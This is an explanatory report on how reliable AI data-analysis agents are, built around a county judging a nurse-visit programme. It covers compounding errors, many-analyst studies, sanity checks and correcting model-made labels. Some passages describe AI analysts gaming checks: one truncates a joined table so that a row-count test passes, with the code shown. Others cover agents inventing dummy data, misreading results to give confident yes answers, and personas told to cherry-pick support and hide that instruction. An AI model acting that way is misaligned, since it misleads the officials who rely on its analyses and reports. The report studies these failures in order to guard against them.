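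The agent sometimes got a correct result from a tool, then misread it or changed its format while writing the answer. This is a handoff error within a single agent. Narasimhan suggests that errors also compounded, since an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed in about 59% of runs of average length. The agent succeeded in only 25% of runs, which corresponds to a success rate of about 75% per step. He acknowledges that the experiment did not separate compounding from other causes.

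The comparison also favoured the form, because Narasimhan designed it to cover all 20 tasks in the test and scored the agent's written answer against the tool's raw output. A more lenient score raised the agent to 35%, still well below the other two methods. All the models were old open ones, so a current agent would probably do better. The form is still a good design for work as predictable as the county's join. The model could fill in the names of the two tables, the matching column and the expected number of rows, and a tested program could do the join and stop if the row count was wrong.

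## Choices on which competent analyses differ

Even if tested programs do every join correctly, the county's agent still has to make analytic choices, which are decisions that have no single right answer and on which competent analysts differ. For example, it should adjust for how many earlier hospital stays each patient had, but it could count stays from the past year or the past three years, and many statisticians would accept either.

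One way to tell a choice from an error is to point it out to the analyst. An analyst who learns that a join has duplicated 1,000 patients will fix it, but one who learns that a colleague would have used three years of hospital history will probably explain why one year is better. The same operation can be either an error or a choice. For example, leaving out patients with no recorded diagnosis is a choice if the analyst does it deliberately for a stated reason, but an error if a statistical routine does it and nobody notices.

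The county's 73% covers only errors, because the product rule counts each step as either right or wrong. Two runs could get every step right and still give the county opposite advice.

### How small choices add up

Suppose the agent estimates that the visits reduce unplanned readmissions by 2.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.75. Analysts usually report a 95% confidence interval, which extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and call the effect statistically significant if the interval excludes zero. Here the interval runs from −3.47 to −0.53 percentage points, so the agent reports that the visits work.

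Another analyst might make three decisions differently. Using three years of hospital history instead of one changes the estimate to −1.6. Leaving out patients with no recorded diagnosis, instead of giving them their own category, also moves it 0.4 points towards zero. Clustering by hospital, which allows for how patients of the same hospital tend to resemble each other, doesn't change the estimate but raises the standard error to 1.0.

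| Alternatives adopted | Estimate | 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | −3.47 to −0.53 | Yes |
| Either history or diagnosis | −1.6 | −3.07 to −0.13 | Yes |
| Clustering | −2.0 | −3.96 to −0.04 | Yes |
| Both history and diagnosis | −1.2 | −2.67 to 0.27 | No |
| Clustering and either of the others | −1.6 | −3.56 to 0.36 | No |
| All three | −1.2 | −3.16 to 0.76 | No |

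Three decisions with two options each make eight possible analyses, of which four find a significant effect and four do not. Switching any one decision to its alternative leaves the verdict unchanged, but switching any two reverses it, so an analyst who tried the alternatives one at a time would call the result robust. All eight estimates favour the visits, so part of the disagreement comes from classifying each result as significant or not.

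### Human analysts disagree too

In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked them whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The estimates therefore ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds.

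Analysts disagree on many questions besides the soccer one. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five researchers reanalyse the data behind it. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original, within a set tolerance. Most still supported the original claim, but the size of the effect often differed, according to *Same Data, Different Results*, an account by the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law. Experienced statisticians also disagreed, and observational studies were less robust than experiments. The county's analysis is observational because nobody assigned the visits at random.

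### Nearly 5,000 AI analyses

Projects like these take months of coordination, so researchers seldom run them. Bertran and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI analysts and tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets:

- the soccer data from 2018
- a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, with the hypothesis that the help makes tasks take longer
- a long-running survey of American voters, with the hypothesis that people who watch more national TV news have policy views more in line with the ideology they claim

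They used four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models) and five personas, which are versions of the instructions with different attitudes. The standard persona was neutral. The negative one suspected that the hypothesis was false, and the positive one was convinced it was true. The confirmation-seeking persona was told to search through many specifications and present the most favourable defensible one. The strongest version added an instruction in capital letters to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis, and told the analyst not to mention this in the report.

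Another model audited 4,946 runs on points such as whether the inference suited the study's design, and 3,303 (67%) passed. It rejected 23% of runs even under the neutral persona, and 57% under the strongest confirmation-seeking one, so the audit caught much of the deliberate distortion.

The runs that passed still disagreed, with estimates in the survey data ranging from negative to positive. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis also depended heavily on the persona. The gap between the negative persona and the strongest confirmation-seeking one was 34 percentage points in the survey data and 66 in the programming trial, with the soccer data in between.

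Bertran and colleagues traced these gaps to ordinary statistical decisions. In the survey data, negative analysts mostly used the survey's weights, which correct for how it sampled people, while the strongest confirmation seekers tended to use unweighted and simpler models. In the programming trial, confirmation seekers removed outliers much more often. In the soccer data, negative analysts often clustered by player, which usually widens the interval. A reviewer could accept any of these decisions in a single report.

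The extreme personas exaggerate what an honest client would see, because few people order an analyst to find support by any means. The audit may also be biased, because the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was one of the four analyst models, and its own runs had the lowest exclusion rate, 18%. Sonnet may have done the best work, but a model may also be lenient towards choices it would make itself. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the audits by hand and found no major disagreements. In under 1% of analyses, an analyst confused the direction of the effect, and the auditor did not reliably detect the error.

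A smaller test suggests that a detailed written specification narrows the spread of estimates. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the specification written by one human team that had analyzed the soccer data, and let them depart from it where they thought necessary. Their estimates clustered around the human team's, and the analysts differed where the team's report had left a decision open. A county that writes down its decisions in advance should get more consistent answers, though the specification itself could still be wrong.

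### The price of a favourable answer

Suppose 10% of an agent's defensible analyses conclude that the visits work. Someone who wants that answer can run the agent again until it appears. If $q$ is the share of analyses that support a claim, the chance that at least one of $m$ separate runs supports it is

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

With $q$ at 10% and 20 runs, the chance is 88%. In a pilot described in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents each tested six hypotheses about the quality of a stock market. The pilot took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, or roughly $10 per agent, so 20 runs would cost about $200. A human analyst can also try 20 specifications, but that takes longer, and colleagues may notice.

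Auditing the chosen report doesn't solve this problem, because that report may be competent. The distortion comes from choosing it over 19 others that nobody sees. An official with no bad intentions may think the first answer looks odd, ask for another run, and stop as soon as the answer looks reasonable. The county would therefore need to know how many runs took place and what instructions the agent received, as well as what the final report contains.

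The low price also helps an honest analyst. Human many-analyst studies showed that a single published analysis leaves out a great deal of uncertainty, but hardly anyone could afford to measure it for a particular question. For about $1,000, the county could run the agent 100 times and publish all the results. Bertran and colleagues recommend reporting a distribution of results in this way instead of a single number. Statisticians call the set of defensible analyses a multiverse and often display it as a specification curve, which sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and shows the decisions behind each one underneath.

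*When AI Analysts Disagree* proposes a similar method, but also raises the possibility that better models will all converge on one "best" specification. If other specifications were equally defensible, the agents' agreement would hide uncertainty that human teams would have revealed.

The share of runs that support a conclusion depends on which options the model tends to pick. If 70 of 100 runs support the visits, that does not mean the visits have a 70% probability of working. A different model or prompt could change the share without any new evidence about patients. Someone also has to decide which analyses are reasonable enough to include, and a biased analyst can tilt the result through that choice too. Bertran and colleagues leave open how to set the standard for inclusion.

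### Two sanity checks

A hundred reports are too many for most officials to read. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem to whether the agent's answer is consistently yes and whether it is yes only when the data contain a relationship.

Their procedure has four steps.

1. Give the agent a dataset and a yes-or-no question, and ask for a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).
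2. Repeat the analysis many times with changes that should not matter to a good analyst. The researchers added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic ones, swapped the names around, or opened the question with a strong statement that the answer is yes, or that it is no.
3. Shuffle the values in every column independently, which destroys any relationship between columns, and run the same variations on the shuffled data. The right answer there is no.
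4. Compare the two sets of scores.

The Yes check tests whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. A computer draws 10,000 new samples, with replacement, from the observed scores and calculates the mean of each. The check passes if fewer than 5% of these means are 50 or below.

The Overlap check measures how similar the scores on real and shuffled data are. If $f_{\text{real}}$ and $f_{\text{shuffled}}$ are smoothed curves of the two sets of scores, each with a total area of 1, the overlap is the area that lies under both:

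$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(f_{\text{real}}(x),\, f_{\text{shuffled}}(x)\big)\,dx$$

An overlap of 0 means the agent's scores completely separate real data from noise, and an overlap of 1 means they don't separate the two at all. The check passes if the overlap is below 0.2, a threshold the researchers chose.

GPT-5.2-Codex analyzed 11 datasets from published research, with 100 runs on the real data and 100 on the shuffled data for each. Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check. The table shows six of the 11 datasets.

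| Question | Mean score, shuffled data | Mean score, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned players get more red cards? | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
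| Do people take fewer precautions for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on others' choices vary with culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

In the schools data, the average score was above 50, but individual scores varied so widely that many resembled scores on noise. Failing both checks means the agent found no good support for a yes. It doesn't prove that no relationship exists. If the question is whether something increased, a real decrease would also fail.

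Each of the 11 datasets got a yes from at least one run, so a user who ran the agent only once could have received a confident yes to any of the questions. For eight datasets, five to ten runs usually gave the same classification as the full 100. The schools data needed about 50 runs to match that classification even half the time, and the mortgage data needed about 100. With only two or three runs, the Yes check can be badly misleading, because if all the scores happen to exceed 50, every resampled mean will too.

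The mortgage result is weaker than "passed both" suggests, because the Yes check measures how precisely the researchers know the agent's average score. More runs can therefore turn a score barely above 50 into a pass. The same mean and spread would have failed with 25 runs instead of 100. Rewolinski and colleagues also tried a stricter comparison, in which the data contained a relationship that explained only 1% of the variation in the outcome, and the mortgage and soccer data no longer passed. The county could similarly compare its results with simulated data in which the visits prevent just enough readmissions to pay for the nurses.

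The agent gave some of its yes answers on shuffled data because it misread its results. In one run, it tested whether having children reduces extramarital affairs and obtained p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are no evidence of an effect, then gave a score of 80. In another, it fitted two models to the data about children's choices, found significant differences between sites in only one, and gave a score of 70. It is legitimate to explore data with several models, but not to base the answer on the most favourable one.

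Asking an agent how sure it is would take less computation than running it 200 times. Rewolinski and colleagues had a supervising agent read each analysis and estimate how many of 100 slightly different repeats would give a higher score. The rank correlation between its estimates and the actual share of higher scores was only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. The stated confidence was less informative on the shuffled data, where no relationship existed and a user would most need a warning.

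The study also compared the agent with the human soccer teams. Three data scientists read the 29 teams' reports and scored them on the same scale. About 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agent's came out as a yes. The agent's scores clustered around 70 and 40, while the human scores were more evenly spread. The agent was somewhat more consistent than people on this question, but the soccer data are famous, and the model may have seen the published answer in training. The study also tested only one main agent.

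An analysis can pass both checks and still be wrong, because the checks can expose an answer that depends on luck or doesn't depend on the data, but not a mistake the agent makes in every run. Suppose the agent's code always contains a faulty join that duplicates visited patients who stayed out of hospital, so every run finds that the visits reduce readmissions. Its scores will be high and stable on the real data and low on the shuffled data, where the duplicates no longer have any connection with readmission.

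### Mapping the choices

If the county's 100 runs disagree, the county will want to know which decisions are responsible. Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE to find this out from the programs. A model splits each program into decisions and groups identical ones under a common name, such as "cluster by player". It then collects competing options into forks, treating two options as competing if one competent analyst could not do both in the same program. For example, clustering by player competes with clustering by referee alone because the same main estimate can use only one of them, but an analyst can both cluster by player and remove outliers. People review the cases that the model cannot settle.

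Balaji and colleagues applied the method to the soccer question, using 204 of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 analyses from Bertran and colleagues and 19 analyses by human teams. They found 317 forks with 777 options. Most forks came up in only a few analyses. To find those that matter, they calculated the effective number of options at each fork:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the share of analyses that took option $i$, and never reaching the fork counts as an option. If analyses split evenly between two options, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 2, but if 90% take the same one, it is only about 1.2. Seventeen forks had a value above 1.5 and came up in at least a quarter of the analyses.

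The method of estimating standard errors was the fork most strongly associated with the verdict, which agrees with what Bertran and colleagues found in the soccer data. The 17 forks together predicted only about 26% of the variation in verdicts among analyses held back for testing. These associations may not be causal, because a confirmation-seeking persona could have influenced both the choice of standard errors and the way the agent read the final result.

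The reports leave out many of the analysts' decisions. Balaji and colleagues could recover from the reports about 64% of the decisions in the AI analysts' programs and 53% of those in the human teams' programs. The exact counts are uncertain because they depend on the model that reads the programs. Rebuilding the forks from identical input gave totals between about 281 and 317, but the most common forks stayed the same. The whole map cost $804, so mapping where analyses differ can cost a sizeable fraction of what it costs to generate them.

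ForkSCOPE's viewer shows how much each fork contributes to the disagreement but hides the direction in which each option moves the answer. A user can commit to an option at each contested fork on its merits, and only then compare the result with similar analyses. Balaji and colleagues have not yet tested this with users. The county could do the same for the eight analyses above by having a statistician decide how to handle hospital history, missing diagnoses and clustering before anyone sees an estimate. It could then report the chosen analysis as its main result and print the other seven beside it.

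## How errors in model-made labels bias an estimate

A model labelled the discharge notes, and some of the labels will be wrong, because neither people nor models read thousands of notes without a mistake. All eight of the county's possible analyses use these labels as if they were all correct, so the errors can distort the estimate even if every later program is correct.

### How a 10% rate becomes 13.5%

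Suppose a model reads the notes on all 10,000 patients and marks those who had an unplanned readmission, and that 1,000 patients (10%) really had one. The model's sensitivity, the share of patients with an unplanned readmission whom it marks, is 90%, so it marks 900 of them and misses 100. Its specificity, the share of patients without one whom it leaves unmarked, is 95%, so it wrongly marks 5% of the other 9,000, or 450 patients. The measured rate is therefore 1,350 out of 10,000, or 13.5%.

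The model labelled 94.5% of patients correctly, yet the rate is a third too high. The two kinds of mistake don't cancel out, because the model has nine times as many chances to mark someone wrongly as to miss someone. If $t$ is the true rate, the measured rate $m$ is

$$m = \text{sensitivity} \times t + (1-\text{specificity})(1-t)$$

Comparing two groups removes some of the error. If 20% of unvisited patients and 10% of visited patients had an unplanned readmission, the model's labels would give rates of 22% and 13.5%. The measured difference would be 8.5 points instead of 10, because the label errors multiply any true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.85 here. The county would underestimate the programme's effect but get its direction right.

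This works only if the model is equally accurate in both groups, and mentions of "scheduled" nurse appointments in visited patients' notes could make it less likely to label their stays unplanned. Suppose the visits have no effect, so the true rate is 10% in both groups. If the model's sensitivity is 90% for both groups, but its specificity is 95% for visited patients and 90% for unvisited ones, the measured rates will be 13.5% for visited patients and 18% for unvisited ones, and the visits will appear to prevent a quarter of unplanned readmissions.

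Model-made labels can give the right overall rate and still bias a comparison between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through a case in which a model scores one group slightly too high and an equally large group too low by the same amount. The errors average zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by twice that amount. The county would miss this if it checked only that the model's total roughly matched the hospitals' own count.

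### More patients, same wrong answer

A larger dataset reduces random variation in which patients are included, but it does not reduce the bias from labelling mistakes. If the true rate is 10% and the measured rate is 13.5%, the 3.5-point bias stays the same however many patients are added. The table gives the usual 95% interval around the measured rate.

| Patients | 95% interval | Contains the true 10%? |
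|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.8% to 20.2% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 11.4% to 15.6% | No |
| 10,000 | 12.8% to 14.2% | No |
| 100,000 | 13.3% to 13.7% | No |

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

The choice of model and prompt adds uncertainty that adding patients doesn't reduce. Another model might have marked 12% of patients or 15%, but the usual interval ignores this variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated the variation from model and prompt choice for ratings of safety and political ideology. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that included it. In the safety ratings, the choice of rating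 model accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%.

Messing recommends a small pilot with several models and prompts, then averaging over whichever matters most. That would give the county a more realistic interval. But if every model misreads "scheduled" in the same way, the average will be as biased as any one of them. Messing notes that finding out which model is right requires outside evidence, such as human labels.

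### How often model labels change a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often these errors alter a statistical result. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets. One task was to decide whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts, with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each regression with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and compared the conclusions.

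The term "LLM hacking" refers to any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it.

| Labels from | Found a difference that human labels did not | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
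| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

GPT-4o's overall risk of a wrong conclusion, 31%, is the average of two error rates, weighted equally. It reached a wrong conclusion for 36% of the hypotheses with a difference in the human labels and 26% of those without one. In a field where most hypotheses are false, the 26% rate would matter more.

Random labels rarely produced a false difference because noise hides differences. GPT-4o's labels did so about three times as often, which suggests that many of its mistakes were more common in one group than in the other, as in the county's "scheduled" example. Some of these results were borderline, where changing a few labels can move a p-value from 0.06 to 0.04. False differences were most common near the 0.05 threshold, at close to 70%, but were still frequent far from it.

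Accurate labels did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.93, but half the conclusions drawn from them were wrong by the overall measure. Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a difference, the estimated size was off by 41% on average. Someone who wants a particular result can also look for a model and prompt that produce it. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result.

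The study removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the harder ones, and treated the remaining human labels as correct. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tried 64 prompts per model and found that a model's labels generally varied more between prompts on texts that divided human annotators. Results might therefore be worse on ordinary data, which includes such texts. The study's models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably label more accurately. But going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters reduced Llama's overall risk by only five points, so a better model alone is unlikely to remove the problem.

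### Subtracting the model's average error

The county can correct its estimate without knowing why the model makes mistakes, as long as someone labels a random sample of patients by hand.

1. The county draws 400 of the 10,000 patients at random, and a clinician reads their notes.
2. Suppose the clinician finds 40 unplanned readmissions. The model had marked 36 of these patients and 18 others, 54 in total.
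3. The model's average error is (54 − 40)/400, or 3.5 percentage points.
4. The model marked 13.5% of the other 9,600 patients. Subtracting 3.5 points gives a corrected rate of 10%.

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. If $f$ is the model's label and $Y$ the hand label, $n$ patients have both and $N$ others have only the model's, the estimate is

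$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big)$$

where $\tilde{X}_i$ and $X_i$ are the notes in the two groups. The 95% interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

The first term under the square root is the uncertainty about the model's error, and the second is the uncertainty about the rate the model would measure in the whole population. The first is usually larger because hand labels are scarce. For the county, the interval is 10% ± 2.4 points, compared with ± 2.9 points from the 400 hand labels alone. Adding the model's labels narrows the interval about as much as adding 210 hand labels would.

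A weighted version improves on this by multiplying the model's labels by a number $\lambda$ in both sums. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the formula above, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and that a suitable $\lambda$ makes it at least as precise as hand labels alone. For the county, the best value is about 0.63, which narrows the interval to ± 2.0 points.

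In large samples, the interval contains the true value about 95% of the time, however bad the model is. The basic method requires the hand-labelled notes to come from the same population as the rest, so the county can't take all 400 from one hospital. The model also can't depend on the hand-labelled data. If the county rewrites its prompt until the model agrees with those 400 labels, the measured error will be too small, and the county will need a new hand-labelled sample.

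Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on problems ranging from protein structure to deforestation. Intervals from uncorrected predictions missed the true value in every application. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, the researchers needed 189 hand-labelled images with the method and 449 without it. The reduction was smaller in an analysis of health insurance, where they needed 5,569 labels instead of 6,653.

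### Correcting a comparison

The county has to measure the model's error separately among visited and unvisited patients, because subtracting one overall error from both groups would leave the difference between them just as wrong. In the example where specificity differs, the model overstates the rate by 3.5 points among visited patients and 8 points among unvisited ones. Subtracting each group's own error gives a rate of 10% in both, which removes the false effect.

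But with 400 hand labels in each group, the interval for the difference is about ± 4.1 points, or ± 3.2 with the best weights. Both intervals are too wide to confirm the two-point reduction the agent estimated earlier. Correcting the labels removes the bias, but the county might need thousands of hand labels to find out whether the programme works.

Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, extends the correction to regressions that adjust for age, diagnosis and so on. It replaces each patient's label with a corrected value:

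$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

Here $\hat{g}_i$ is a prediction of the hand label from the model's label and other information about the patient. $R_i$ is 1 if the clinician labelled the patient and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the patient's chance of being sampled.

If the county samples 4% of patients, the sampling probability $\pi_i$ is 0.04. A patient outside the sample with a prediction of 0.3 keeps the value 0.3. If the same patient is in the sample and the clinician finds an unplanned readmission, the value becomes 0.3 + 0.7/0.04, or 17.8. The value is this large because each sampled patient stands in for 25, and the values average out correctly over the whole dataset. The county then runs its regression on these values. The method splits the patients into several parts and predicts each part from hand labels in the others, to avoid testing a prediction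 on the data that produced it.

The guarantee again holds in large samples, even if $\hat{g}$ predicts poorly. It requires the county to know every patient's chance of selection, which must be above zero. The clinician can read more of the notes on which the model's confidence seems low, but must also sample from the rest, because otherwise the correction would miss the mistakes the model made with high confidence.

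In one of Egami and colleagues' tests, a model labelled misinformation with 78% accuracy. Intervals from its raw labels contained the true share of misinformation less than 1% of the time, compared with 96% after correction with 100 hand labels. On hate speech, where the model's accuracy was 36%, the corrected intervals still contained the true value 94% of the time, but they were hardly more precise than intervals from hand labels alone. The correction is less reliable with very few hand labels. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that with 25 hand labels, the intervals contained the true value more than 86% of the time on all 17 tasks, which is good but short of 95%.

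*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts typically need to label 5% to 10% of the texts. This is a rough guide at best, because the precision of the correction depends mainly on the number of hand labels, not their share of the texts. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the model's probability for each label, instead of only its top choice, can also affect precision. The county wouldn't have to program the two correction methods itself, because the free packages ppi_py and dsl implement them, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026).

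### Do the corrections work in practice?

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce wrong conclusions. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without a correction, still produced false differences in 30% to 38% of cases. Design-based supervised learning reduced this rate substantially, and a related method called confidence-driven inference brought it down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. However, the corrected analyses missed many more real differences, with the miss rate rising by up to 60 percentage points. Missing a real difference could lead the county to close a programme that works.

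On average, analysing only the human labels worked best. With 1,000 human labels, this reduced the overall risk to about 20%. The result seems to contradict the promise that a well-chosen weight never does worse than human labels alone. This may be because researchers have to estimate the weight from the same few labels. It may also be because humans labelled up to 70% of the texts in some tasks, which left little for the model to add. The county has far more notes than its clinicians can read, so the model should be more useful there.

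### What the guarantee leaves out

Both methods treat the hand labels as correct. If the clinician and the model both mistake hospital transfers for unplanned readmissions, neither method detects or corrects the error. To address this, Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, have human coders label the random sample and an expert review a random part of it. Their method uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected sample to correct the model's labels. In their tests, intervals kept the intended coverage, and error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone. The expert must also review some notes on which the coders agree, because the coders can make the same mistake.

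*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes a method that needs no hand labels and instead compares at least three imperfect labels for each text. This would be cheaper, but three models that misread a text in the same way look the same as three accurate ones, so the county would have to be confident that its models err in different ways.

The original version of design-based supervised learning also corrects only for labelling errors in the outcome. If a model had labelled each patient's diagnosis and the county had adjusted for it, the errors would be in an explanatory variable and would need a different correction. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) proposes one and reviews several others.

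None of these methods can fix errors elsewhere in the analysis, such as a wrong estimand or a faulty join, which do the same damage however accurate the labels are. The 95% figure therefore covers only errors from labelling and sampling, and the county has to estimate separately how often the whole pipeline goes wrong.

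## Checks, repair and voting

Correcting the labels removes one source of bias, but the county's agent can still open the wrong file, duplicate patients in a join or misread its own results. A check is anything that accepts or rejects a step's output, such as a test, a second program or a person. If a step has error rate $e$, and its checks catch and repair a share $c$ of the errors, the error rate that remains is

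$$e_{\text{left}} = e(1-c)$$

With $e$ at 5% and $c$ at 90%, an error remains in 0.5% of steps. The chance of completing 20 steps with no remaining error rises from 36% to 90%. Achieving the same gain without checks would require a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

The formula assumes that the check acts before the next step uses the result. The two-state recovery model described earlier also allows for later repair, when the error may already have spread.

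### When a check does harm

Correcting an error requires detecting it and then repairing it, so $c$ is the detection rate times the repair rate. If a check detects 95% of errors and the agent repairs 80% of those, $c$ is 76%, and the chance of a clean 20-step run is 79%.

Checks also raise false alarms. If a check rejects a share $f$ of correct outputs, and the agent breaks a share $b$ of those while trying to repair them, the remaining error rate becomes

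$$e_{\text{left}} = e(1-c) + (1-e)\,f\,b$$

At the original 5% error rate, the agent gets 50 of 1,000 steps wrong. If $c$ is 90%, the check leads it to repair 45 of them. If $f$ is 10%, the check also raises 95 false alarms on the 950 correct steps, and if $b$ is 5%, the agent breaks about five correct results in response. About ten errors remain, and a 20-step run has an 82% chance of containing none. Without the false alarms, five errors would remain and the chance would be 90%.

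The same check would slightly harm a better agent. If the agent got only five steps in 1,000 wrong, the check would remove 4.5 errors and introduce about five. A county that upgrades its model should measure the false alarms again, because a check that helped the old model may not help the new one.

Two checks that each catch 90% of errors would together miss 1% of them if their misses were unrelated. In the hallucination-snowball experiment, however, the later checks mostly missed the same errors as the first.

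### What each kind of check can establish

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The computer could carry out the instructions | Any wrong result that looks normal |
| Assertion or test | The output has a stated property in the cases tested | Every property that nobody wrote down |
| Independent recomputation | Two separately written programs agree | Mistakes that both programs contain |
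| Reviewing model | Another model found no fault | Mistakes the reviewer would also make |
| Formal proof | The program meets its specification for every permitted input | A wrong specification |

The table lists the checks roughly from weakest to strongest, but the reviewing model is hard to place. It can check whether the analysis answers the county's question, which no test or proof does, though its approval doesn't guarantee that the analysis is correct.

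Figures in *SciNav* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) show that successful execution is weak evidence that a program is correct. Zhang and Sun tested agents on ScienceAgentBench, a set of programming tasks from bioinformatics, chemistry, geography and psychology. In one method, the model wrote a program and then had up to ten attempts to debug it using the Python interpreter's output.

| Model and method | Program ran | Result was right | Ran but was wrong |
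|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single attempt | 42.2% | 7.5% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o, with debugging | 71.2% | 14.7% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with debugging | 59.8% | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with debugging | 84.3% | 22.5% | 61.8% |

Debugging roughly doubled GPT-4o's success rate. It also raised the share of tasks that ended with a program that ran but gave the wrong result, from 35% to 57%. Only about one in four of the additional programs that ran gave the right result, so fixing a crash usually produced a silent error. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would score higher, but the interpreter still doesn't check whether a result is right.

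Tests can catch silent errors, provided that the agent doesn't find a way to pass them without doing the task. Suppose the county requires the joined table to have 10,000 rows, and the faulty join produces 11,000. The agent could pass the test by adding one line:

```python
joined = joined.head(len(patients))
```

This keeps the first 10,000 rows and deletes the rest. The assertion now passes, but the table has lost some patients and still contains others twice. An agent that keeps rewriting its program until a test passes will stop at the first version that passes, whether or not it fixes the fault, so this can happen without any intent to deceive.

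The dummy data that agents invented in the particle-physics and biology studies could also have passed a test that checked only for a file with the right columns. The county can make such shortcuts harder by keeping its tests where the agent can't edit them and by testing several properties at once. For example, a count of distinct patients would probably catch the truncated table, which has the right number of rows.

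Independent recomputation means writing a second program from the same instructions and comparing the answers. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that already used it. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. Neither system had to decide which program was right, because each had a safe way to stop. The county can also stop safely, by leaving the programme's funding unchanged while somebody investigates.

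A reviewing model checks the code, the output or the report for faults. It can detect that an analysis adjusts for something the nurses were supposed to change, even if nobody wrote a test for that. But it can also approve obvious mistakes. The AI auditor used by Bertran and colleagues did not reliably detect analyses that got the direction of an effect wrong.

Formal proof gives the most certainty of any check, but it covers the narrowest claim. A programmer writes a specification in a formal language and a proof that the program satisfies it, and a proof checker verifies each step. For example, the county could prove that its join returns exactly one row per patient for every possible pair of tables, including pairs nobody thought to test.

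The proof would not establish that the analysis needs one row per patient, or that the visits log is complete. If the specification counts hospital transfers as readmissions, the proven program will always count them that way. Some steps also have no usable specification. Nobody can write down in formal logic what makes a discharge note describe an unplanned stay, so the county uses a model to read the notes.

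### Can a model correct its own work?

Developers often ask a model to check its work before it continues. This can help if the model made a random mistake, because a second attempt may not repeat it. It is less likely to help if the model misunderstood the codebook, because it will review the program with the same misunderstanding.

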